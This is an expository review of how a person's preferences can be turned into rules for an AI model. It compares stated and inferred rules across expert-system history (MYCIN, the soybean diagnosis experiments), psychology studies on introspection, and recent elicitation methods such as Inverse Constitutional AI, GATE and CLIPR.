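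One study compared four elicitation techniques with eight archaeologists who specialised in flint tools and eight who specialised in pottery. Protocol analysis, in which experts think aloud as they work, was the least efficient. This fits poorly with Ericsson and Simon's view that thinking aloud is the most trustworthy kind of verbal report.

But the researchers measured efficiency by rewriting everything as if-then statements in English, counting the conditions, and dividing by the minutes spent on the session and the rewriting (Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow, 1999, *The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods*). Card sorts and laddered grids produce material that is already close to rules, while a transcript of someone thinking aloud takes a long time to convert. Protocol analysis, which uses these transcripts, did eventually capture a large amount of knowledge,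 some of it hard to acquire by other means. A language model can convert a transcript in seconds, so the technique's main disadvantage in 1990 may no longer matter much.

The count also didn't measure whether the rules were correct, because nobody had a complete set of rules for flints to compare them with. Asking the expert to check the rules may not settle this. In *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques*, Schweickert, Burton and colleagues (1987) mailed the rules from three techniques back to a lighting expert for review and found no evident difference between techniques in the proportion she accepted.

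A related study used 32 geology students, whose teachers could supply the correct answers. Shadbolt and colleagues report that each student's rules covered only around 30 percent of the field, although the students who thought aloud misidentified very few rocks. Together, the 32 students covered the field well. Another student could therefore state most of what any one student left out, which supports the claim that people leave out things they could have said. The study could not test whether some knowledge is impossible to state, because it compared the students' rules with knowledge their teachers had put into words.

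### Preferences that change under questioning

Explaining a preference can change it, whereas a geology student who explains an identification badly doesn't change the rock. In Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), 49 students rated strawberry jams, some after writing down why they liked or disliked each one. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the ratings of students who had not analysed their reasons correlated at 0.55 with experts' rankings, compared with 0.11 for students who had. In a second study, with 243 students choosing college courses, both analysing reasons and evaluating every attribute of every course moved choices further from expert opinion.

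Wilson and Schooler proposed that giving reasons draws attention to the wrong criteria. A taster might focus on a jam's chunkiness because it is easy to describe. But most of the students tasted all five jams before giving reasons for any of their reactions, so they may have forgotten details. The MIT Press Reader cites five people in an early version of the study who gave their reasons straight after each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, though five is too few to show much.

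Agreement with experts is also a questionable test of which jam somebody likes. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accepted this objection in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* and ran an experiment that avoided it. They showed 43 students five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous ones, and asked 22 of the students to write down why they liked or disliked each poster. Every student then chose one in private to take home. Of the 22 students who had given reasons, 14 took a painting, compared with 20 of the 21 who had not.

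About three weeks later, callers asked the students whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up, and how much they liked it. Those who had given reasons were less satisfied. The callers reached only 40 people, but the experiment compared the students' choices with their own later opinions, which is the right comparison for a preference.

If this also happens with emails, a model that asks Ruth why she prefers one draft may lead her to prefer the other, and then accurately record a preference that she no longer holds a month later. This may be less likely with kinds of email she knows well. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which giving reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics but not of people who knew a lot. Ruth has turned down hundreds of bookings, but she may have less settled views about an email announcing a death.

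People may sometimes have no preference until somebody asks for one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper on the human judgements used to train language models, draws on work by the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued that people often construct preferences when questioned instead of recalling them. The classic evidence is the preference reversal, in which people choose one option but assign a higher value to the other. For example, a gambler may choose a likely small win over an unlikely large one, yet ask a higher price to sell the unlikely one. Neither answer is obviously the gambler's real preference.

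Constructed preferences can still look orderly. Schilbach's (2020) lecture slides, *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences*, list an effect that Dan Ariely and colleagues called coherent arbitrariness. They asked students whether they would buy various goods at a price taken from the last two digits of their social security number. Students with higher digits then offered to pay more, but most of them still valued a rare wine above an ordinary one. Ruth's listed preferences could be consistent in the same way and still depend on which example the interviewer showed her first.

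### What makes a preference rule wrong?

Laboratory tests could in principle expose an error in one of MYCIN's rules, because those rules were about the world. Ruth's rules are about Ruth herself, so the only evidence of an error is what she chooses and what she later endorses.

People's choices can disagree with the rules they state. Suppose Ruth says she likes to explain her refusals, but explains only 8 of the 20 she sends. She may care about explanations less than she said, she may have been too busy to write them, or she may make an exception for people who have already asked twice that she didn't think to mention. Reconstruction accuracy would count against the rule in all three cases. But if she was just busy, she would probably want to keep the rule, since an assistant would have time to add the explanation. No equivalent of a laboratory test can decide between her choices and her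 opinion of them.

A wrong rule is even harder to define when the preference was constructed during the interview, because there was no earlier preference for the rule to misdescribe. It seems most sensible to call such a rule wrong if Ruth would not give it again when asked in another way, or would not stand by it after seeing the emails it produces. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* distinguishes weak preferences from answers that don't reflect a preference. Someone who picks A over B in 75 percent of contexts may have a real but weak preference. Someone else may have no underlying preference, or may be responding to the order of the options. A model should record the weak preference as weak and should not write a rule in the other two cases.

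Answering consistently does not guarantee that people can state their own rules accurately either. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) compares how people ranked the importance of different features with rankings inferred from their responses. The gap between the two rankings was not significantly different for people whose responses were stable over time than for people whose responses were not.

But Ruth can make some rules correct by deciding on them, an advantage that experts lack. A physician, for example, cannot decide which bacterium a patient has. If Ruth says "from now on, every refusal gets a reason", she is setting a policy, and it does not matter whether she has correctly identified the causes of her past behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson's findings therefore matter much less for rules she adopts than for rules meant to describe her existing taste. She might dislike the results of a policy,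 but she could see them and change the policy.

### Is the valuable part what rules cannot hold?

In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) goes much further than Polanyi and argues that the valuable capabilities of language models are exactly the ones that rules cannot capture. Cheng reasons that if a set of human-readable rules could describe everything a language model does, it would be equivalent to an expert system, and that no such set can exist because expert systems are weaker than language models. Cheng argues that the same conclusion applies to human skill.

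The weak step is the comparison with expert systems. The expert systems people built were weaker than language models, but this does not show that every possible set of rules would be. A language model runs on explicit arithmetic, and each step is simple enough to write down. Nobody can read the whole computation because it involves billions of numbers, so the obstacle seems to be length. Cheng rejects that kind of explanation for human skill, including Collins's view that the physics of cycling could be spelled out in principle. Cheng's example is a butcher whose best wrist angle depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, and so on. If-then rules handle such relationships badly, but equations routinely describe continuous relationships between variables.

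Even if no readable set of rules can capture all of an expert's skill, the rules that people can write down can still be valuable. MYCIN's rules were enough to give good advice, and Eli Lilly's were enough to take over Phil's data checks. The history supports a weaker claim, that experts often know valuable things that nobody managed to write down as rules.

This weaker claim is also less of a problem for preference rules than it was for expert systems. RULE200 had to contain everything MYCIN needed to draw its conclusion. A preference rule such as "Always explain a refusal" can leave out the wording, because the executor can already write a polite email. The rule only has to supply what is particular to Ruth, and she can state some of that. The rest may be as hard to put into words as how we recognise a face, which was Polanyi's example. She may see at once that a draft sounds too cold for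 a club that has used the hall for 20 years, without being able to say which words make it cold.

It is not clear how much of a person's taste is like this. Chen and colleagues found that people differed consistently in how much weight they gave to features such as length. But adding information about the individual improved predictions of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of what people in general prefer. Half the participants had six conversations or fewer, too few to estimate their taste well, so the small gain does not show that individual taste is unimportant. A model that has seen only a few of Ruth's choices would also have too little data to estimate her taste well.

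## Do rules inferred from choices work better than rules people state?

Ruth can reject a draft as too cold even when she can't say what is wrong with it. Experts, too, could often decide cases more easily than they could explain their decisions. Some researchers therefore stopped asking experts for rules. They used rule induction, as META-DENDRAL had, but on cases that experts had already decided.

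### The soybean experiment

The best-known comparison of the two methods is *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples* (1980), in which Michalski and Chilausky produced rules for diagnosing soybean diseases both ways. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) describes the resulting program, PLANT/ds, which covered 17 common diseases. It used 41 descriptors, such as the month, the rainfall and whether the leaves had spots with yellow halos. The researchers picked descriptors that a grower could report without a microscope.

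For the first rule set, plant pathologists described how they diagnosed each disease, and the researchers wrote the descriptions down as rules. Each rule separated significant signs, which made up 80 percent of its score, from confirmatory signs, which made up the other 20. The rule for powdery mildew had three significant signs: a date in August or September, abnormal leaves, and mildew on the upper surface of the leaves. Its two confirmatory signs were low rainfall and a temperature at or above normal. A plant with all three significant signs and one of the confirmatory signs scored

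$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9.$$

In the article's example, the same plant scored 0.79 on the rule for downy mildew. The program ranked powdery mildew first. It gave downy mildew as an alternative because it listed every disease within 0.2 of the top score.

A computer program wrote the second rule set from a few hundred cases that plant pathologists had diagnosed. Some of its rules were odd. One of the two ways to satisfy the rule for purple seed stain required only normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size, so the seeds did not have to be purple.

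The researchers then tried both rule sets on 340 cases:

| | Expert-derived rules | Induced rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct disease listed first** | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| **Correct disease listed at all** | 96.9% | 100% |
| **No diagnosis** | 2.1% | 0% |
| **Average number of diseases listed** | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The induced rules ranked the right disease first in about 332 cases, compared with about 244 for the expert-derived rules. But the expert-derived rules nearly always included the right disease somewhere on the list. It seems that the pathologists had mentioned most of the relevant symptoms and that the rules weighed them poorly against each other. The researchers may be partly to blame, because they had assumed the 80/20 split and applied it to every disease.

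Bratko and Michie give different figures in *Some comments on rule induction*, 83 percent for the expert's rules and over 99 percent for the induced ones, and credit a 1976 paper. The gap in the 1983 results depends heavily on what counts as correct, since it is 26 percentage points for first choices and 3 points for the whole list.

The comparison wasn't entirely even. The researchers experimentally set the minimum score for a diagnosis at 0.65 for the expert-derived rules and 0.80 for the induced ones, and picked a different formula for combining evidence in each set. If they used the 340 test cases to make these choices, both results are somewhat inflated. The induced rules probably also benefited from learning on records much like the ones in the test, whereas the pathologists were describing soybean diseases in general. *PLANT/ds Revisited* (Uhrik, 1982) showed that the program handled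 incomplete data badly with either set of rules, a weakness this test may not have exposed.

### Errors in the rules and the data

A more awkward problem emerged in 1992, when Bloedorn's *Soybean data explanation* passed on a note by Marion Edwards, a teaching fellow at the University of Buckingham who had tried to rework the 1980 analysis. According to Edwards, that analysis used 15 diseases, 290 training cases and 340 test cases.

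Edwards found suspect conditions in two of the expert-derived rules. The rule for rhizoctonia root rot required below-normal rainfall, but all ten cases in the archived data had above-normal rainfall. For phyllosticta leaf spot, the expert-derived rule required normal or higher rainfall and the induced rule required normal or lower. Edwards could not tell which was right, because a second data file from Michalski's group conflicted with the first.

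The archived data had errors too. In 144 cases the plant was recorded as having a normal stem but also as having fallen over, apparently because somebody swapped the codes for yes and no. Edwards tried some of the expert-derived rules by hand and could not reproduce the published results, even for simple ones.

The two suspect conditions can't explain much of the gap. If they had made the expert-derived rules miss every case of both diseases, that would account for 20 cases out of a difference of about 88, plus any cases of other diseases that the faulty rules misclassified as one of these two. Correcting the contradictory records also made little difference, raising the average rate of correct identification in Edwards's analysis from 82.9 to 83.0 percent. The failure to reproduce the results is more serious, because nobody outside the original group had confirmed the exact percentages.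 The induced rules probably did do better, but the reported 97.6 and 71.8 percent are not a reliable measure of how much better.

It's also unclear whether the suspect conditions made the test unfair. If a pathologist misspoke or a researcher misheard, the error is a normal risk of getting rules by asking. If it was a misprint in the paper, it has nothing to do with either method.

### What induction still needs from the expert

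Rule induction still depended on experts. Bloomfield's *Capturing Expertise by Rule Induction* examined Expert-Ease, a commercial package that could build a decision tree from up to about 300 examples. Somebody still had to choose the examples and the attributes that described them, and Bloomfield asked why experts who could not explain their decisions should be any better at making those choices. Adding a single example could also change the tree substantially.

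Bloomfield gave Expert-Ease ten points on a graph, each labelled by whether it lay on the line $Y = X$. For example, (1, 1) and (3, 3) were on the line, and (2, 1) was not. A person spots the rule quickly, but the program could test only one coordinate at a time, so it divided the graph into blocks that happened to separate these ten points. It would then classify any new point by the block it fell in.

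Bratko and Michie replied that no rule can go beyond the vocabulary available to it, and that this applies equally to rules people write by hand. If somebody had supplied the attribute "X equals Y", the program would have found the rule. They also said experience had repeatedly shown that experts can supply good examples, and cited the soybean result. Michie was a director of the company that supplied Expert-Ease, so that claim calls for some caution, but the point about vocabulary is right. Today, by contrast, a language model that reads Ruth's drafts can propose "choose the one that doesn't apologise twice" without anybody having listed apologies as an attribute.

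### Fitted weights and stated weights

Psychologists were studying the same contrast with numerical weights. They had a judge rate many cases described by the same factors, then used regression to find the weights that best reproduced the ratings. They could then compare these weights with the ones the judge stated. *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968) applied a related technique to two stockbrokers who rated the growth prospects of stocks on 11 factors. Slovic could tell from the ratings alone how each broker used the factors, including many instances where one factor's influence depended on another. He thought the technique might give experts some insight into their own thinking.

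*Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* found that weights fitted to people's judgements reproduced those judgements more accurately than the weights people stated. When people described essentially a weighted sum, in which each factor counts for a fixed amount, the stated weights gave nearly the same predictions as the fitted ones. The two sets of predictions agreed much less when people said that the weight of one factor depended on the others.

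Regression finds the weights that best reproduce the judgements it is given, so a weighted sum with stated weights can at best match the fitted weights on those judgements. A fair comparison tests both on new cases. Even then, fitted weights may have only a small advantage when people have a simple policy and are given the factors to consider, as people choosing homes were in Morris and colleagues' experiments.

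*Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) reported that linear models fitted to judges' decisions predicted real outcomes better than the judges did, probably because the models apply a judge's policy more consistently than the judge does. According to the subtitle, models with random weights also outperform the judges, which suggests that choosing the right factors often matters more than weighting them precisely.

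An inferred rule could be more consistent than Ruth in the same way, for instance when she accepts a poor draft because she is in a hurry.

### Inferring rules from pairs of answers

The closest modern relative of the soybean program is *Inverse Constitutional AI*, which works from recorded choices between two answers. The method has five steps:

1. A language model reads one pair at a time and proposes several rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
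2. The program groups rules that have similar meanings.
3. It picks one rule at random from each group and discards the duplicates.
4. A language model applies each remaining rule to every pair and votes for the first answer, the second answer, or "not relevant".
5. The program discards rules that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10 percent of pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of choices they get right minus the number they get wrong, and keeps the top few.

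The testing matters most. When the researchers removed the testing steps (4 and 5), performance fell on every dataset they tried. A language model can always produce a plausible reason for a choice, as Nisbett and Wilson's participants could, so each reason has to be tested against the other choices.

Two numbers describe a single rule. Clifford and colleagues define them as

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{choices the rule applies to}}{\text{all choices}}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{choices it predicts correctly}}{\text{choices it applies to}}.$$

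Suppose Ruth has made ten choices between two drafts, and a model has proposed two rules:

| Rule | Applies to | Correct on | Coverage | Accuracy | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Choose the shorter draft** | 10 | 7 | 100% | 70% | 4 |
| **Choose the draft without exclamation marks** | 4 | 4 | 40% | 100% | 4 |

Step 5 would rank these rules equally. Suppose an executor follows the rule about exclamation marks where it applies and the rule about length everywhere else. The executor gets all ten choices right if the four involving exclamation marks include the three that the length rule gets wrong, but only seven if the length rule already gets those four right. Reconstruction accuracy on these choices could therefore range from 70 to 100 percent with no change in either rule's coverage or accuracy.

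This also happens with real data. Clifford and colleagues found that a refined procedure, ICAI+, produced rules with better coverage and accuracy but raised reconstruction accuracy by only about one percentage point.

### How well the inferred rules predict

The first experiments used GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, which are now old. One dataset, AlpacaEval, had 648 pairs of answers, each judged by four people. The researchers drew 65 pairs for writing the rules and another 65 for testing them. They compared a model that had the rules with the same model picking the better answer without them. The rules made almost no difference, because the model already shared most of the majority's preferences.

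To test whether the rules could change the model's answers, the researchers reversed every choice. GPT-4o then agreed with 27 percent of the choices without rules and 66 percent with them. That is a large change, but anyone who knew about the reversal could have scored about 73 percent by flipping the answers GPT-4o gave without rules. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance, even with rules that GPT-4o had written. GPT-4o scored 61 percent with rules written from 324 pairs instead of 65, so more data did not obviously help.

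Clifford and colleagues reran the method with six model set-ups, some using newer models such as GPT-5.4-mini. A language model following the rules got 64.5 percent of held-out choices right, averaged over three datasets, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

This is lower than the 97.6 percent for soybeans, but the two tasks are hardly comparable. A disease produces roughly the same symptoms each time, whereas these datasets pool the choices of many people who disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves. We also can't infer much about Ruth from the pooled results. The researchers wrote separate rules for two individual users, and each list fit its own user better than it fit the other user. But those users had made only 9 and 12 choices, and the researchers tested the rules on the same choices they had used to write them, so three rules could fit partly by luck.

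Learning from edits, which might have produced Ruth's limit of 100 words, has had an even more artificial test. Gao and colleagues' version, CIPHER, outperformed the alternatives they tried on both of their writing tasks, but the user was GPT-4, and they left testing with people for later. Somebody had already put the simulated user's preferences into words, and CIPHER only had to recover that description. Its success therefore can't show whether edits reveal preferences that a person is unable to state.

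### Finding the features first

A third method finds the differences between answers before anyone describes them. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) convert each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to represent each difference using a few features from a fixed set. They used 32 features per dataset, about four of which were active for each pair.

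A language model then looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". To check the description, another model uses it to label up to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard it if the labels don't track the feature. Finally, they estimate how much each feature affects people's choices:

$$\Pr(y=1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell).$$

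Here $y$ is 1 if the person chose the first answer, $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, and $\ell$ is the difference in length between the answers. The function $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. The weight of interest is $\beta_j$, and including $\ell$ separates the feature's effect from the effect of length. This is close to what Slovic did with the stockbrokers, except that Slovic started with 11 known factors and this method has to find its own.

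Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets and measured its predictions by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Predictions from the features had an average AUC of 0.672. A reward model, a neural network trained to predict choices without giving reasons, scored 0.766. Part of that gap may come from using only features that people can read.

In *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of how harmful different people consider AI behaviour to be, models also predicted a user's ratings better from examples of that user's own ratings than from a written profile of the user's values. If only prediction mattered, Ruth's assistant might do better to keep her past choices and skip the rules.

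None of these studies tests the question as directly as the soybean experiment did. A similar test would require asking people for their rules, inferring a second list from their choices, and testing both lists on the same people's later choices. Going by Chen and colleagues' results, the outcome would probably depend on how concrete the stated rules were.

### What choices leave out

Choices don't come with reasons. If Ruth's drafts without exclamation marks also tend to be shorter, her choices fit a rule about punctuation and a rule about length equally well. Statisticians have the same problem with fitted weights, because measures of a factor's importance often disagree when the factors are correlated, according to *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing*. *Inverse Constitutional AI* acknowledges that quite different lists of rules can explain the same data equally well,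 and that a rule which predicts people's choices may not be one they used. The soybean rule that ignored the colour purple worked because other signs were enough to tell those diseases apart.

One remedy is to ask people a little more when they choose. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* has people say which features they preferred as well as which option. Someone who says they picked a mushroom for its colour and shape implies that its weight doesn't matter. People can still misreport their preferences, but the problem is perhaps milder because the question is about one recent decision.

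Movva and colleagues found some evidence that such explanations are informative. They took 5,000 choices that people had explained in writing and had a language model compare each explanation with the four features active in that pair. At least one feature matched in 60.4 percent of cases, compared with 33.3 percent for four features chosen at random from the inactive ones. The features were identified without using the explanations, so these matches reflect independent agreement.

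Choices also reveal nothing about differences that never came up. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures how often the two answers in a pair differ in particular traits. One answer used more bold and italic text in 60 percent of pairs from a general-purpose chatbot comparison site, but in only 2 percent of pairs from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values. PRISM therefore offers little evidence about whether its participants like bold text. If Ruth's assistant always opens its drafts with "Dear", her choices between them will never reveal that she would prefer "Hello", though she could probably say so quickly if asked.

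Finally, people don't always endorse the habits their choices reveal. In data from LMArena, a site where visitors vote between chatbots' answers, Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and that votes against refusals often favoured toxic content. In PRISM, *Inverse Constitutional AI* tested the rule "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It applied to 97 percent of pairs and matched people's choices in 58 percent of those. Presumably nobody in the study wanted answers that were too long. People may have chosen the longer answers for their extra detail.

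Someone has to decide which of the habits inferred from choices to keep. Movva and colleagues changed the labels on harmful examples in the LMArena data, which improved safety by 37 percent on a standard benchmark without reducing overall performance. For a personal assistant, the decision is Ruth's, and written rules make it easier than a more accurate model she can't read. She can look at "prefers refusals without a reason", realise that it describes a month when she was overworked, and delete it.

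Bloomfield doubted that this kind of review did much to protect expert systems from bad rules, since an expert might approve an induced rule just because it sounded reasonable. Ruth could likewise approve a rule that misdescribes her past behaviour, though this would matter less if she were adopting the rule as a policy.

The engineers who used rule induction also found that it worked best when the expert took part. Bratko and Michie reported that it was often faster and more accurate than interviews when a knowledge engineer and an expert used it interactively. An assistant could similarly infer that Ruth prefers short refusals, show her the rule, and ask when it shouldn't apply.

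## Does a language model interview people better than a knowledge engineer did?

Asking Ruth when a rule shouldn't apply is a short interview. In the 1980s a knowledge engineer did the interviewing and was usually a beginner in the expert's field. According to Buchanan and Shortliffe's *Knowledge Engineering*, the exchange was very slow and sped up only as each learned more about the other's work.

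The experts had to learn more about the program than the MYCIN group expected. The group had assumed that an expert could write a new rule without looking at the old ones or knowing how the program combined certainties. But some experts wanted to see similar rules before assigning a certainty to a new one, so that they could compare the strength of the evidence. Sometimes they also needed to know how the program would use the rule. An expert who does this for months may start describing the field in the program's terms.

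The anthropologist Diana Forsythe thought that engineers' assumptions affected the whole process of knowledge acquisition. She began fieldwork in American AI laboratories in 1986 and described it in *Engineering Knowledge* (1993). The engineers she observed treated knowledge as something they could extract from an expert's head. They relied more on interviews than on watching people work, though they had little training in interviewing. Forsythe argued that they counted as knowledge mainly what one person could state explicitly and a program could store. They tended to leave out, without meaning to, habits that colleagues shared or that showed only in the work itself. In a later paper she described a program meant to inform migraine patients, which largely reflected neurologists' ideas of what patients ought to know.

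Forsythe observed a few laboratories, so her evidence can't show how much worse the resulting systems were. But it points to an error that testing could easily miss, because the people who chose the test cases shared the assumptions behind the rules.

### Programs that questioned experts

The Stanford group tried to remove the engineer from some of these conversations. TEIRESIAS, the program that helped experts trace a wrong diagnosis to a faulty rule, also analysed the existing rules to find what each kind usually contained. It could then check a new rule against these patterns. In a well-known demonstration, the expert entered a rule that mentioned the site of the culture and the type of infection. TEIRESIAS displayed a message that most such rules also mentioned the organism's point of entry, and offered to write the missing condition.

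That reminder helps an expert who has forgotten something, but it also pushes new rules towards the pattern of the old ones. An expert with a good reason to leave out the point of entry has to resist the suggestion. TEIRESIAS needed an existing rule base to find patterns in, so it couldn't help with the hardest part of the job, agreeing on the concepts at the start.

ROGET, which James Bennett described in 1983, was an attempt at that part. It interviewed experts who wanted to build a system on EMYCIN, which was MYCIN's inference engine without the infection rules. ROGET asked about the system's purpose, the available evidence and how the evidence led to conclusions. It contained no knowledge of the new subject, only some general knowledge of how earlier rule bases were organised. For example, it distinguished "hard" evidence from instruments from "soft" evidence such as a patient's own account.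 This probably made its questions more sensible for another diagnostic problem than for anything organised differently. *Knowledge Engineering* calls ROGET an important step but adds that much remained to be done.

These tools also could not explore unfamiliar topics with an expert. When someone entering a rule used a term that EMYCIN did not recognise, the program first tried to correct the spelling. If that failed, it prompted the person to say whether the term was new and to define it, whereas a human interviewer would have asked why the term mattered.

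### Interviews without rules

A language model can ask users why they prefer something. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested how much a model's questions reveal. In their method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), a language model asks a question, reads the answer and then decides what to ask next. The model that predicts the user's decisions receives the whole transcript, without anyone first turning the answers into rules.

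The experiments involved 388 people and three topics: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings look like valid email addresses. Each person spent up to five minutes on one method. In the GATE groups, GPT-4 asked open questions or yes-or-no questions, or made up cases for the person to judge. The others wrote a description of their preferences or, in the articles task, rated existing articles. Everyone then judged new cases: 16 articles, 28 theft scenarios or 54 addresses.

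GPT-4 estimated the probability that the person would say yes to each case. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. Li and colleagues measured how much each method improved on the score GPT-4 got with no information about the person, and gave more credit for improvements that came early in the five minutes.

Open questions did better than ratings or written descriptions for articles, and better than written descriptions for email addresses. They did about as well as written descriptions on the question of stealing bread. Part of the advantage was speed, and although GATE was generally still ahead after the full five minutes, the differences were not always statistically significant. People found answering the questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding.

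People also overestimated how much their descriptions covered. Those who described their taste in articles rated the coverage of their descriptions at 5.3 on average on a seven-point scale before seeing the test cases, and 3.9 afterwards. In the email task, one person wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk but later accepted one ending in .edu. A question about universities might have brought out that exception.

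GATE's score depended on how well its predictions matched people's later decisions, so a mistaken answer in the interview lowered the score. The study therefore partly tests whether people know their own preferences. But participants could look back at their conversations while judging the new cases. Li and colleagues told them to follow their intuition if it conflicted with what they had said earlier, but could not check whether they did.

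### From answers to rules

CLIPR, the system that learned one user's taste in cold drinks, adds the step that GATE leaves out. Hyk and Saisubramanian designed it for choices among a few possible actions, such as which drink a robot should bring. It works as follows:

1. CLIPR starts with a small set of example requests and possible actions. The examples do not show which action the user prefers.
2. A language model looks for features on which the actions differ, such as temperature or sweetness, and that the conversation has not yet settled.
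3. The model asks the user about one of these features. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it judges that it knows enough or reaches a limit, which was 15 messages in the benchmarks.
4. The model writes a numbered list of rules from the conversation and the examples.
5. The executor applies the rules to new requests in batches. The user accepts each decision or names the right one.
6. If accuracy drops unusually far, the model may ask another question and propose a revised list.
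7. CLIPR adopts the revision only if it passes a check against past decisions.

In step 6, CLIPR compares the accuracy of the latest batch, $a$, with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of all batches so far. It considers asking the user when

$$\mu - a > \alpha\sigma,$$

where $\alpha$ was 1.5 in the main experiments. Suppose Ruth's assistant has averaged 80 percent with a standard deviation of 10 points. A batch at 60 percent is 20 points below the average, which is more than 15, so the model looks into it. A batch at 70 percent passes without comment. When the test does trigger, the model first sees only the overall accuracy and decides whether to examine individual failures, which should make it less likely to rewrite a good rule because of one odd case.

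The test responds to drops in accuracy, so it can miss a rule set that was bad from the start. CLIPR always considers asking a question after the first batch, but after that, rules that fail on a steady 40 percent of requests cause no drop and may never prompt a question. The test can also miss a drop early in a run. With three batches on record, none can be more than about 1.41 standard deviations below the mean, so at $\alpha = 1.5$ the third batch cannot trigger the test, however low its accuracy.

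The check in step 7 is

$$\text{Acc}(R_{\text{new}}, S) \geq \text{Acc}(R, S),$$

where $R$ is the current list, $R_{\text{new}}$ is the proposed one, and $S$ contains the decisions that the user has judged since the last accepted revision. The MYCIN group's regression tests used a lasting library of old cases. CLIPR empties $S$ whenever it adopts a revision, so a change that passes today could undo something that an earlier revision fixed.

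### How CLIPR performed

Hyk and Saisubramanian first tried CLIPR on three benchmarks. In AmbiK, a kitchen robot receives ambiguous requests. In Housekeep, the system decides where household objects belong, and in Mobile Manipulation it chooses which object to fetch. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, averaged over five language models:

| Benchmark | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER, better version | Examples with correct answers | No preference information |
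|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AmbiK** | 83.3 | 64.0 | 72.8 | 82.8 | 50.3 |
| **Housekeep** | 47.8 | 33.8 | 44.4 | 38.1 | 28.0 |
| **Mobile Manipulation** | 67.1 | 60.3 | 57.7 | 27.4 | 30.8 |

CLIPR had the highest average on every benchmark and needed up to 96 percent fewer calls to a language model than methods that learn from continual feedback. On AmbiK, though, it was only half a point ahead of a model given some examples with the right answers but no rules. On Housekeep it led CIPHER, the method that infers preferences from a user's corrections, by 3.4 points, but that lead does not mean much because CLIPR's results varied widely between models (a standard deviation of 15.3 points).

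Most of CLIPR's accuracy seems to come from the first interview. In one set of runs, the version without later feedback scored within about two points of the full system on every benchmark.

Rules written by one language model often worked when another model applied them, and occasionally worked better than the second model's own rules. The results varied with the benchmark and the pair of models. If Ruth switches assistants, she could take her rules with her.

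Hyk and Saisubramanian also tested whether CLIPR could recover from bad information. It improved significantly when it started with no rules, but less when it started with rules that contradicted the user's preferences. In another test, a person deliberately gave it misleading answers. The check on past decisions rejected 58 of the 60 revisions that followed and raised average accuracy by 1.6 to 4.7 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. But the check used verdicts from the benchmark's answer key, which stayed correct throughout. Someone who is mistaken about a preference might both answer the question wrongly and approve the wrong past decisions, and the check would then reject revisions that corrected the mistake.

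The answer keys are a bigger limitation. AmbiK's original annotators had disagreed about what the robot should do, so Hyk and Saisubramanian replaced their answers with those of an invented user, defined by 57 rules such as choosing ceramic plates over plastic ones. For Mobile Manipulation they used ranked lists in which, for example, a request for cola always means Coke if there is any. In both benchmarks, the user was effectively a small rule base. A system that writes rules should do well with such a user, and the results are weak evidence of how it would do with people whose preferences don't take the form of rules.

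### The study with 30 people

Hyk and Saisubramanian then had 30 people aged 18 to 30 try CLIPR, GATE and CIPHER in random order. In CLIPR and GATE, the model asked up to five open questions about kitchen preferences. The researchers then tested each method on 55 new scenarios. Fourteen resembled the examples CLIPR had used to plan its questions. The other 41 depended on the same seven preferences but changed the setting, for instance by adding a new object or dietary restriction or by moving outside the kitchen.

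| Scenarios | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiar kinds of case** | 84.0% | 69.5% | 61.4% |
| **New kinds of case** | 87.3% | 85.3% | 80.5% |

On familiar cases, CLIPR beat GATE by about two scenarios out of 14, a statistically significant difference. On new cases, its lead was less than one scenario out of 41, and Hyk and Saisubramanian report a significant advantage only over CIPHER. Participants also rated CLIPR less effortful and less frustrating than the other two.

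All three methods did better on the new cases, even though these were supposed to be harder. In a separate test with a simulated user, language models that knew nothing about the user got 53 percent of the familiar cases right and 78 percent of the new ones. This suggests that a model could guess the answers to most of the new cases, which leaves little room for either rules or transcripts to help.

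The same test suggests that simulated users are much easier to interview than people. GATE scored 95.7 percent on the familiar cases with the simulated user, slightly better than CLIPR's 94.3, but only 69.5 percent with people. The comparison isn't exact, because the simulated results average five models and the study with people used one. But the simulated user was a language model told to answer truthfully from a written profile and to express no strong preference when a question fell outside it. People forget things, and may construct a preference because somebody asked.

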